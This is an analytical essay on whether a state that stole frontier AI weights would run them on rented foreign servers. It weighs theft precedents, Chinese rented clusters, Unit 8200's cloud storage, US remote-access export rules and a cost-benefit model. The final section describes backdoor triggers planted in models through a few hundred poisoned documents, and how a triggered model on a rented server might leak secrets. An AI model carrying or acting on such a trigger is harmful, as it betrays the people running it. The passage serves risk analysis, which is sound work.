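Model weights are much larger than most stolen documents. Z.AI's GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion weights. If each took up one byte, the file would be 3 terabytes, and sending it at one gigabit per second would take nearly seven hours. An attentive thief might notice so much data leaving a server that normally sends only text. But seven hours is a short time, and data centers commonly have faster connections.

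A secret tool can also be lost when other hackers get a version of it and use it themselves. The security company Symantec reports in *Buckeye* that Buckeye, an alleged Chinese hacking group, attacked a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 with tools from the Equation Group, which experts widely link to the NSA. Most people first learned of these tools in April 2017, when a mysterious group called the Shadow Brokers published them. Buckeye had combined a version of DoublePulsar, a program that gives hackers hidden access to a computer, with its own attack tool. Someone kept using both until at least September 2018, ten months after US prosecutors charged three alleged members of Buckeye.

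Nobody outside these organisations knows how Buckeye got the tools. Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt them from network traffic it captured during an Equation Group attack, and finds less support for the idea that Buckeye got into a poorly protected server or that an insider leaked them. If Symantec's preferred explanation is right, the case is only a loose parallel to weight theft, because attacking a computer with a hacking tool sends at least part of the tool to the target, while using a stolen model sends out questions and answers but not the weights. An eavesdropper who captured enough of the answers could distil the model, but would not get the weights themselves.

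There is also little reason to think that these cases have scared spies away from rented servers. The NSA published its account of the Iranian case in October 2019, and three years later the Pakistan-based group was still leaving stolen files where Turla could reach them. Hackers need foreign servers to disguise where they are working from, so they may have felt they had no choice. But a state with enough chips at home could run a model there instead.

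### Whether the thief ever had the model to itself

A thief could reply that it would lose very little if the model were stolen again, because it never had exclusive possession. The developer has had the model all along. If China stole an American model and Russia then copied it from a server in Malaysia, China would be no worse off against the United States. The American developer might already be selling access to the model, and Russia might have stolen its own copy from California. Schneier (2019), in *Leaked NSA Hacking Tools*, described a similar uncertainty about the Equation Group's tools. China and Russia might each have stolen them from the NSA, or one might have taken them from the other, and he thought nobody knew which.

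This objection is right about a thief whose only serious rival is the victim. Such a thief may not mind sharing what it stole. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can distil the resulting model, and Beijing would presumably welcome that.

A thief with a dangerous neighbour has much more to lose from being robbed. If Pakistan stole a frontier model to get ahead of India, and India copied it from a rented server, Pakistan would have funded the theft and lost its advantage. The loss would be greater still if criminals took the model file and published it. The thief would then lose its lead over every country that could not have stolen the model itself, and its domestic opponents could use the model too.

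Re-theft can also reveal the original theft. If a second thief is careless and the victim recognises the second thief's copy, the investigation may lead back to the server it came from. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu describe a computer in the Middle East so valuable that six groups had put spying software on it. Researchers investigating it discovered the Equation Group, one of the most skilled of the six. A careful thief could likewise be exposed because someone less careful had found the same server.

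The argument about exclusive possession also does not apply to the thief's questions or the training it added, which only the thief had. For a thief that mainly fears the victim, having these copied may be a bigger loss than having the weights copied.

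## What states and their companies already run on foreign servers

Nobody has publicly documented a state running stolen weights abroad, so the evidence must come from other valuable things states and companies have put on foreign machines. Chinese AI developers train their own models in rented foreign data centers. An Israeli intelligence unit stored intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe, and government hackers routinely work through other countries' computers. They all accepted some risk of exposure, and outsiders discovered all the cases below.

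### Chinese companies' rented clusters

The United States does not let Nvidia sell its advanced Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, but until November 2026 it generally let those companies rent them in other countries.

| Customer | Place | Chips | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Jakarta | About 2,300 Blackwells | The Wall Street Journal traced the chips |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | About 36,000 Blackwells, planned | People familiar with the plan told the Wall Street Journal |
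| Tencent | Osaka and Sydney | A large share of 15,000 Blackwells | A person who knew of the deal told Barron's |
| Alibaba | Southeast Asia | Number not public | Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times |
| Moonshot AI | Thailand | Number not public | A White House official accused the company |

INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. According to PC Gamer, the Silicon Valley server maker Aivres sold 32 racks of servers to an Indonesian telecoms company for around $100 million. Tom's Hardware reports that lawyers considered INF Tech's use of the chips in those servers completely legal.

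ByteDance, which owns TikTok, made a much bigger plan with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips*, although Aolani said it was then operating only about $100 million worth. ByteDance was thus prepared to rely for a large part of its research on a company that had never run hardware on nearly that scale.

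Tan writes that Chinese customers have also reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years, which would give a patient intelligence service time to get inside the data centers. He also counts at least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. These entities resemble a state running a stolen model more than ByteDance does, but they may not have obtained the access they sought, and their plans for the technology are not public.

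These companies own the models they run, so their behaviour is limited evidence of what a thief would do. If a technician in Malaysia recognised ByteDance's model, that would not expose a theft. Alibaba has even less to lose, because it publishes many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. A spy who copied one of these from a rented server before its release would gain at most a few months' early access.

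Chinese tech companies also go abroad mainly for training, which someone who steals a trained model can skip. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times story, reports that they increasingly use Chinese chips for inference. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that they train their most advanced models abroad and use domestic chips largely for less demanding inference. They also run models in Southeast Asia for customers outside China. But they accept exposure for training because that is where they most need the best chips, which doesn't show that a Chinese agency would accept it just to run a model.

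Chinese technology companies keep some of their work in China because they are not allowed to take private data out of the country. If a Chinese client wants a model trained on its own records, the training has to happen there. A state that stole a model could likewise keep its secret reports at home. The Irish Times reports that DeepSeek also trained its models in China, but the company had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the American bans and was working closely with Huawei. It may have stayed for those reasons rather than out of fear of foreign servers.

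### How their names came out

Not all the companies in the table were open about what they were doing. Datasection, a Tokyo cloud company, announced that "one of the world's largest cloud-service providers" would use its chips, but did not name the customer. According to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, a person who had learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan identified the customer as Tencent. The Financial Times, quoted by Wccftech, reported that Tencent dealt with Datasection through a third party. When a reporter asked Datasection's chief executive whether Tencent was the customer, he replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable.

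Tencent's name came out despite a middleman and a discreet operator, and nobody needed a search warrant or hacking to learn it. A deal that size involves bankers, suppliers, landlords and engineers, any of whom might talk. A state renting servers on the same scale to run a stolen model would face the same risk, although these people would probably know only who was paying and not what the model was.

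ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot in July 2026 of using GB300s, a type of Nvidia Blackwell chip, in Thailand. Moonshot had released its Kimi K3 model the week before. Kratsios said the company had probably used the chips for training. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with him, according to Stan's *White House* (2026).

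Kratsios did not name the company in Thailand that had provided the chips. If he was right about the rest, the United States had learned where a foreign developer was working and on what hardware, and was willing to publish this to make a political point. That should worry a state with a stolen model. Days later, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), the enforcement arm of the US export control agency began listing the countries where Chinese companies use Nvidia chips remotely. Such a list would also help an intelligence agency look for a stolen model, though mainly if the thief was Chinese.

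But we can't use the table to estimate how often customers are identified, because it omits those who have stayed hidden. It also omits anyone who considered renting abroad and decided it was too risky. And a thief could operate on a much smaller scale than these customers. A 3-terabyte model, the size of GLM-5.5, would fit in the memory of about 20 Blackwell chips, with some left over for running it. INF Tech's cluster of 2,300 chips could hold more than 100 copies. Journalists found that cluster, but this is weak evidence that they would find one of 20 chips, or even 200.

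Scrutiny of foreign data centers does not seem to have deterred Chinese companies from using them. In November 2026, the New York Times reported that American authorities had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed was a Chinese intelligence asset, which China denies. Reuters' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to lock in more chips abroad, and that smaller AI developers were considering approaching large providers in Southeast Asia. The companies feared that the US government would stop them from renting chips abroad, which it moved to do within days.

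### The drives carried to Malaysia

A Chinese developer that trains a model abroad has to move its data out of China and bring the model back. In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives in their suitcases, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025). The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, and sending that much data over the internet could have taken months. The engineers had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program, because it would be hard to change much once they left.

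They came home with several hundred gigabytes of data, including the weights of the model they had trained. The company may not have trusted the Malaysian servers with a finished model, or it may simply have wanted to use the model in China. Whether it left a copy behind is not public, but the weights were on the rented servers throughout the training.

A thief would carry the weights in the other direction. Several hundred gigabytes would fit on just one of the 60 drives, so the thief would not need suitcases or months of uploading. But the thief would be more exposed, because the stolen copy would have to stay on the servers for as long as the thief wanted to use it, whereas the engineers could leave once they had finished training.

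Huang and Lin also show that an operator may help hide who its customer is. The Chinese company had first rented from the data center through a subsidiary in Singapore. After Nvidia and its suppliers tightened their checks on who was using their chips, the data center asked the company to rent through a Malaysian company instead, thinking this would attract less attention. Such help would suit a thief that wants an operator to ask few questions, but it also means the operator knows that the customer has something to hide. In this case, people involved in the trips described them to the Wall Street Journal, which also found the new company's registration papers.

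### Beijing's draft controls

The Chinese government may be more cautious than its companies. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

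The two kinds of access differ in where the weights are. If a Chinese developer answers a customer in Jakarta from a server in Hangzhou, the weights stay in China, but if it runs the model in Jakarta, somebody there might copy them. The draft would control the second arrangement but not the first, so Chinese officials evidently see the added risk of putting a model on a foreign server.

They may not have been thinking of spies, though. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, and Beijing might also want to keep its best technology from foreign competitors or gain leverage in talks with Washington. The draft's exemption for technology that is already public would fit any of these motives. It is unclear how the controls would treat a model that a Chinese company trained in Malaysia, since its weights would have been abroad from the start.

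Even so, the draft may be a better guide than ByteDance's leases to what a state would do with a stolen model. ByteDance chose its servers to compete with other companies. A state agency with a stolen model would need its government's approval, and a government that wants control over where companies deploy their own models would presumably be at least as careful with a stolen one. But the same government has watched its companies train abroad for years, so it is clearly willing to accept some exposure when those companies need the chips.

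### Unit 8200's phone calls

The closest precedent for a state running a stolen model on foreign servers is Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the NSA, which put its own secrets on a foreign company's servers. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and a Hebrew news outlet published a joint investigation on 6 August 2025. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that the unit wanted to keep recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls but lacked room on military servers. In late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, won Microsoft's support for a separate area within the company's cloud.

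Leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The recordings came to as much as 8,000 terabytes, according to a Guardian article quoted by the German research group Informationsstelle Militarisierung (2025). The unit had told Microsoft that it intended to move up to 70 percent of its data, including secret and top secret material, to the cloud.

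Israel's justice and finance ministries had warned that lawsuits abroad could force cloud companies to hand over the data. In 2022 the justice ministry added that human rights laws in France and Germany might lead to orders restricting services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was working on a similar law. Some people in the unit were uneasy about keeping sensitive information overseas, and one source said it would have been much cheaper for the unit to buy its own servers. Another source said that "cloud" and "Microsoft" were buzzwords to Sariel, who went ahead anyway.

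Unit 8200 chose foreign servers despite a written warning and, by one account, a cheaper alternative. Its commander's enthusiasm and a large budget mattered more. The deterrence argument assumes a thief who weighs the risks carefully, which Unit 8200 does not seem to have done. An agency with a stolen model could also choose foreign servers for equally poor reasons.

People who knew about the project exposed it. The reporters interviewed 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents. They published where the recordings were stored, how much space the military's data took up and what the unit used the recordings for. There is no public evidence that an outsider listened to the recordings. Microsoft said it had not known that the unit was storing civilians' calls. An intelligence source found it hard to believe that the company's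 Israeli executives had not guessed, since they knew the unit had run out of storage space and the files were audio.

The unit reacted faster than Microsoft. According to Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, it appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the investigation's publication and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft announced a formal review on 15 August and cut off the unit's access to some storage and AI services only on 25 September, seven weeks after the story came out (Microsoft, 2025).

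Unit 8200 would have needed an average speed of about 100 gigabits per second to move 8,000 terabytes in a week. A 3-terabyte model would take about four minutes at that speed, so a thief with some warning could save anything it had added to the model. Amazon could offer Unit 8200 storage, which is plentiful, but a thief would need a cluster of scarce chips from an operator unaware of the same news.

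The unit does not seem to have suffered greatly. Microsoft kept the Israeli military as a customer for other services, and an Israeli official played down the effect of the decision, SC Media reports. The loss of secrecy was harder to undo. The military had said that Microsoft was not storing or processing data for it, but Smith's message to Microsoft's staff contradicted that claim. A state running a stolen model on foreign servers could also deny it, but could not make the server operator support the denial.

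Microsoft acted under its own terms of service. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes that private companies as well as governments may now hold "kill switches" over state surveillance programs. A thief therefore cannot rely on a tolerant host government alone, because an operator with customers and employees in many countries can stop the service on its own.

A state that rents openly can bargain over this risk. In October 2025, Davies and Abraham reported that Google and Amazon had accepted unusually strict controls in a cloud contract with the Israeli government, which allowed them to sidestep legal orders. A front company could hardly ask for similar terms without making the operator wonder who it was. Meanwhile, *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200* (אדלסון, 2026) reports that Microsoft announced stricter checks on its contracts with security bodies worldwide and new ways for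 employees to report concerns.

In other respects, Unit 8200 had much less to fear than a thief would. Microsoft knew who its customer was, Israel is a close partner of the United States, and the recordings did not belong to an American company. Microsoft could wait for a review before acting against a valued client.

### Why hackers' servers are a poor comparison

State hackers routinely rent or hijack foreign computers to disguise themselves, even though other hackers sometimes steal from them there. In September 2024, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had disrupted a network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices in the United States and elsewhere, including home routers and cameras. The department said that Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing-based company, had built and controlled the network, which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used to disguise their attacks.

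With a court's permission, the FBI took over the servers that controlled the devices and sent commands that disabled the malicious software. The operators tried to move the network to new servers and flooded the FBI's systems with traffic to stop the operation. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that the bureau and its partners found the new servers within hours and that the operators then abandoned the network.

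The operators lost a useful tool, but it was not hard to replace. Millions of routers are badly protected, and the programs that control them are small enough to run on almost any rented machine. Hackers expect to lose such servers from time to time, so their willingness to use them is weak evidence of whether a state would risk something it could not easily set up again.

A thief whose stolen frontier model is discovered on a foreign server can't simply move it to another that afternoon, as hackers often can with their tools. The thief can easily replace a lost copy of the weights, but not the hardware. A frontier model needs many powerful chips with very fast connections between them, so it can't run on a network of hijacked home routers. The thief could hijack part of an AI data center, but the operator would probably notice expensive chips doing work nobody had paid for. Renting chips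 leaves a contract and a trail of payments, and the longer the model runs, the more time outsiders have to find it.

A thief also doesn't need to run the model abroad to hide where its cyberattacks come from. Its staff could use the stolen model at home to plan and carry out the attacks, and send only the attacks through hijacked routers abroad.

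## What rented compute offers, and how to weigh it against exposure

A thief runs a stolen model on rented foreign servers mainly to get chips it lacks at home, or to get them sooner. How much that is worth depends on what it wants to do with the model. A small secret project needs so few chips that many states could find them at home, but a service with very many users might need more than even China could spare. The deterrence argument holds only if the expected loss from exposure is greater than this benefit.

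### What the thief gets

The most obvious benefit is better hardware, such as the Blackwell chips that Chinese companies have rented abroad because they could not buy them. In February 2026, Tang and Tran called remote cloud access "a path of least resistance" around the controls on shipping chips.

A Chinese agency may also face limits from its own government on which chips it can use in China. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* cites a November 2025 Reuters report that new state-funded data centers in China must use chips from domestic suppliers. An intelligence service could probably get an exemption, but it would have to ask for one, which it could avoid by renting servers abroad through a front company.

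Renting is also quick, while a large data center commonly takes a year or more to build. By then, free models might have caught up with the stolen one. But a small installation doesn't need a new building. A thousand Blackwell chips and their cooling draw roughly two megawatts, which an existing government data center might be able to supply.

Cost is unlikely to decide whether a thief rents or buys chips. At the late November price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, a type of Blackwell chip, renting 1,000 chips costs about $1.2 million for a week and $63 million for a year. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta suggests a purchase price of around $43,000 a chip, which the rent would exceed after about eight months. A thief that could buy the chips would save little or nothing by renting them for a year. Renting is much cheaper for a week, but most states could afford either.

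An agency might also want to keep the model away from other parts of its own government. To run it at home, the agency might have to request chips from a national computing center, whose managers would want to know why it needed them. A rival agency might then demand a copy of the model. If the agency rented chips abroad through a front company, fewer people at home would need to know about the model. This motive is speculative, and the secrecy would also make it harder for the government's leaders to notice if the agency was taking foolish risks.

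### Chips at home

Most published figures on domestic alternatives to renting foreign compute concern China. In March, the Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, estimated that new US licensing rules could let up to one million advanced chips into China, the vast majority of them Nvidia H200s. It estimated that China's own factories would produce the equivalent of about 250,000 H200s in 2026, about a quarter of the computing power that the imports could add.

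The Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, argues that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, cannot catch up with Nvidia. In 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek still used Western hardware to produce most of its output, and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. A thief would avoid the training delay because its model is already trained. But it might have to adapt the model to chips the developer never intended to use, which would take skilled engineers and some time.

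Licensed imports have so far added little. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* lists the performance limits the United States set in January 2026. The H200, from the generation before Blackwell, falls within them, but Blackwell's B200 does not. Spheron (2026), a cloud company, writes that the Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but that none of the chips had shipped by the middle of the year. Beijing had told companies to pause their orders, and Chinese customs had told import agents that the chips were not allowed in. The Institute for Progress's figure of a million chips is therefore an upper limit, though Beijing could relax its restrictions if it needed the hardware badly enough.

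Smuggling seems to have brought in far more. In the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip and its cooling draw two kilowatts, that is about 750,000 chips.

Much of the evidence for this estimate is private, but the authors also point to public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of the gap exists because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that aren't restricted. But the servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is hard to explain unless many of them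 contained AI chips. This is good evidence of large-scale smuggling, although it cannot confirm the estimated total.

If the true total were a tenth of the estimate, China would still have about 75,000 smuggled chips. Most presumably belong to companies that are already using them. A Chinese intelligence service with a frontier model and the leadership's support could probably take a few thousand of them, whereas a smaller state might have none to take.

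### How many chips a stolen model needs

Suppose a thief steals a model with two trillion weights and stores each one in a single byte. The file takes 2,000 gigabytes, so the thief has to spread it over several chips. The chips also need working memory for each conversation. If this adds a quarter to the total, one running copy needs 2,500 gigabytes. AI chips usually come in servers of eight, so the figures below round up to whole servers.

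| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips for one copy | Chips for 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 32 | 3,200 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 24 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 16 | 1,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 24 | 2,400 |

The copies would not all run at the same speed. The thief could also store each weight in half a byte, which would cut the number of chips needed by about half but make the model's answers somewhat worse.

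The number of people a copy can serve depends on the model's design, the length of the documents they give it and how long they are willing to wait. If one copy can handle 100 users at once (an illustrative figure), a secret unit of 100 analysts would need two to four servers, which would fit in a small room. Even a state under an arms embargo could probably obtain that many.

A service for 10,000 simultaneous users would need 100 copies. The users might be AI agents rather than people, so a large hacking operation could have that many users without employing 10,000 hackers. The 1,600 B200s in the table have about the same computing power as 3,600 H200s, or 1.5 percent of China's domestic output for 2026. China could spare that much computing power for an important project. A country that makes no AI chips and can't easily import them would have far more reason to rent.

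Serving a million simultaneous users would take 160,000 B200s, which have about one and a half times the computing power of China's entire domestic chip output for the year. Even China would then have to rely heavily on foreign chips, whether imported, smuggled or rented. But a service that large would be hard to keep secret wherever it ran, so the thief that most needed rented chips might have little secrecy to lose by renting them.

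### What the remote access rule requires

Until November 2026, US export law mostly did not cover rented computing power. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department decided in 2009 that its export controls did not apply to cloud computing, and confirmed this in 2014.

The remote access rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign customers. These are entities headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo,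 such as China, Russia or Iran.

Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for a significant volume at more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. For a B200, the corresponding calculation is 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. Aggregate TPP adds up the chips:

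12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

This is a small amount of computing power for training a frontier model. An earlier US licence exception allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year, which the government notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* described as well below what the most advanced training required. But 333 B200s could run 20 copies of the hypothetical stolen model and serve 2,000 users at once. A thief that needed less could stay below the threshold, unless the data center also served other covered customers and had to count the total it provided to all of them. The rule also counts separate data centers as one if they are linked to share work.

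Operators that already served covered customers above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days to continue serving them. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of Nanos and colleagues' article, gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. An operator that later takes on such customers, using chips it bought for another purpose, also needs a licence.

Operators also have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. This may worry a thief with a stolen American model more than the licence itself. An operator applying for a licence would presumably have to tell the US government who the customer was, which would give the government a lead.

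The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. An operator relying on this exemption would need some idea of what its customer was running, so it would have a reason to ask questions that cloud companies don't usually ask.

### Government bodies and intermediaries

It is not entirely clear whether the rule covers a foreign government that rents chips in its own name. The introduction refers to "companies", but the description of the licence requirement refers to "an entity". A ministry or intelligence service is not ordinarily called a company, but it could easily count as an entity headquartered in Beijing or Moscow. A cautious operator would assume the rule applies. This may matter little in practice, because an agency with a stolen model would probably rent through a company anyway.

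The rule is clearer about intermediaries. It covers "direct or indirect access", so a data center cannot avoid the licence requirement by selling to a reseller in Singapore that it knows will pass the computing power to a Chinese company. US export law also counts awareness of a high probability that something is true as knowledge, so an operator that deliberately avoids finding out who its customer is may still be liable. An operator that checked carefully and was deceived would have a much better defence.

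The rule does not control stolen weights themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for exporting the weights of some advanced models, but the government never enforced it, and the November rule formally removed the control category for model weights. An operator that hosts a stolen American model may therefore still break US export law, but only because of who its customer is.

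### Effects on price, supply and exposure

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan.

Suppliers and lenders quickly became more cautious. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips. AIAIAI.FYI says that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled after the rule. This is one firm's count after barely two weeks, and much of the business may still resume.

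Rental prices could rise or fall as a result. Fewer new chips in the region should push prices up, but operators that lose Chinese customers will have spare capacity and might offer discounts to others. A Chinese thief would have fewer operators to choose from, while a thief from a country the rule doesn't cover might find renting easier and cheaper.

Exposure should increase for both. American companies are exempt from the licence requirement in those five countries, so they will probably own a larger share of the new chips there. More of the newest hardware in Southeast Asia may therefore belong to companies that a careful thief would avoid.

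The rule could also change what Chinese companies do abroad. They have mostly gone there to train models, but SemiAnalysis, as summarised by AIAIAI.FYI, suggests they may now train at home and run models overseas. That would make sense because a developer can run separate copies in small installations, while training a large model requires thousands of connected chips. A state running a stolen model would then look more like an ordinary Chinese customer to an operator.

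### Doubts about enforcement

The Commerce Department has to enforce a rule it may not have wanted. The department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called this unprecedented and took it as proof that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also accused the department of obstructing action on Megaspeed and chip exports. McGuire inferred the department's attitude partly from a press release, and officials who disliked the rule could still enforce it properly. But the Megaspeed case is a separate reason to doubt that they will, because 17 months passed between the inspection and the blacklisting.

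The government also has limited leverage over chips that are already abroad. An existing data center that keeps serving covered customers without a licence faces "future export restrictions", which would worry an operator that plans to expand but might not worry one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so an operator might challenge them in court.

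Nanos and colleagues point out another gap: Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. This might help a company training its own model, but a state that had stolen an American model would presumably avoid running it there.

These weaknesses matter less if operators are afraid of breaking the rule. The banks that suspended loans and the companies that stopped shipments did so before the government had punished anyone under the rule. An operator deciding whether to accept an obscure customer would probably consider the risk of losing access to future chips and loans, even if it thought prosecution unlikely.

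### Weighing the gain against the risk

A thief can compare renting with its best alternative at home by using a slightly fuller version of the earlier formula. It should rent if

*V* > *D* × *L* + *C*,

where *V* is the value of the extra capacity, *D* is the chance of discovery during the rental, *L* is the loss if discovery happens, and *C* is the cost of precautions. *V* is the same as the earlier *G*, and *D* replaces *p* × *q*. The precautions might include setting up a company, paying intermediaries and keeping the most useful but sensitive questions at home.

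The figures below are invented. They describe a thief that has a few dozen suitable chips at home and is considering renting servers, either to test a single copy for a week or to run 100 copies in service for a year. The chance of discovery is 1 percent a week in both cases, which compounds to 1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41 percent over the year.

| | Week's test | Year's service |
|---|---|---|
| Value of extra capacity | 0.2 | 60 |
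| Chance of discovery | 1% | 41% |
| Loss if discovered | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of precautions | 1 | 5 |
| Expected loss plus precautions | 2 | 46 |
| Better choice | Stay at home | Rent |

The thief should run the test at home, even though a week abroad is much less risky than a year. It already has enough chips for one copy, so renting gains it almost nothing. Even if discovery were impossible, the burden of the precautions would outweigh the value of the rented capacity. The result would change if the thief had no suitable chips and renting was the only way to find out whether the stolen file worked. In that case, it should rent if it valued that knowledge at 5 units.

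The year's service is a closer decision. If the weekly chance of discovery is 2 percent instead of 1, the chance over the year rises to 65 percent and the expected loss plus precautions reaches 70 units, so the thief should run the model at home. No government could reliably tell a 1 percent weekly risk from a 2 percent one before renting the servers, so it would have to make this important decision largely by guessing.

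The simple formula also overstates the value of renting, because it counts a full year's value even if someone discovers the model early. If discovery ends the service, a thief facing a 1 percent weekly risk can expect about 41 weeks of use. The value of the extra capacity then falls from 60 to 47, barely above the 46 units the thief has to weigh against it. A longer rental could also increase the loss, since an outsider might collect more of the thief's questions.

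A thief with far more or far fewer chips at home would find the decision easier. If its own chips could provide most of the service, the extra capacity might be worth only 10 units, and it should not rent at either level of risk. If it had almost no chips, the same capacity might be worth 150 units, and it should rent at either level, even allowing for the chance that discovery would cut the service short.

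The remote access rule can change the result without making discovery more likely. If finding a willing operator and passing its checks raised the cost of precautions from 5 units to 20, the total for the year's service would be 61 units, slightly more than the capacity would be worth even if discovery did not cut the service short. But the thief with no chips would still have good reason to rent.

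## Which thieves would accept the risk

Premise 5 of the case for deterrence, that the thief has a tolerable alternative to foreign servers, is true of only some thieves. Whether a thief has one depends on how many suitable chips it has at home, how much it values secrecy, whether it fears penalties, and how long and how widely it would run the model.

| Thief | Suitable chips at home | Value of secrecy | Fear of penalties | Likely length and scale of use |
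|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Enough for a secret project, too few for a very large service | High | Moderate, because it can retaliate | Long, possibly wide |
| North Korea | Very few | Moderate | Low | Long but small |
| Iran | Probably few | High | Fairly low | Long but small |
| Russia | Some, bought through intermediaries | High | Fairly low | Long, moderate in scale |
| Ally of the victim state | Enough for a small service | Very high | High | Small, perhaps only in a crisis |
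| Company that its government tolerates | Often fewer than it wants | Moderate | Moderate | Long and wide |
| Criminal group | Almost none | Low | Fears arrest more than sanctions | Short |

Published evidence supports the chip entries for China and North Korea and, less strongly, for Russia. The other entries are inferences from how these actors behave in other matters.

### China

Lohn (2026), who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a US congressional commission in April that China's incentives to steal American AI were "mixed" (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). Lohn thinks China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently. But the best models now give hackers a real advantage, and Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from the public, so China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do.

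American AI companies also hold lists of thousands of software flaws that their models have found, and Lohn says these lists make the companies more attractive targets. A thief that mainly wanted to break into computers might do better to steal a list, which it could use without AI chips, than to steal a model and have to find somewhere to run it.

Beijing blocks American AI services and has held back imports of American AI chips. Lohn suggests that Chinese leaders may fear relying on foreign technology that could be cut off in a crisis. He doesn't discuss where China would run a stolen model, but this fear is a reason to run it in China, where the developer could not switch it off, rather than on a rented foreign server, where the server's operator could.

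Lohn also thinks Chinese leaders worry about triggers, which are hidden responses trained into a model. The model behaves normally until a particular word or situation sets one off. He cites research in which 250 planted documents were enough to create a trigger, and leaked Anthropic code that included a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. He infers the leaders' worry from the strict rules Beijing imposes on Chinese AI developers, which are only indirect evidence.

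A trigger would be copied along with the weights to any server, so it is mainly a reason to test a stolen model thoroughly before trusting it. But the server's location affects how much harm it could do. On an isolated machine in China, the model might write flawed code but could not send secrets abroad. On a rented server it might do both, and an outsider who knew the trigger would have a better chance of setting it off.

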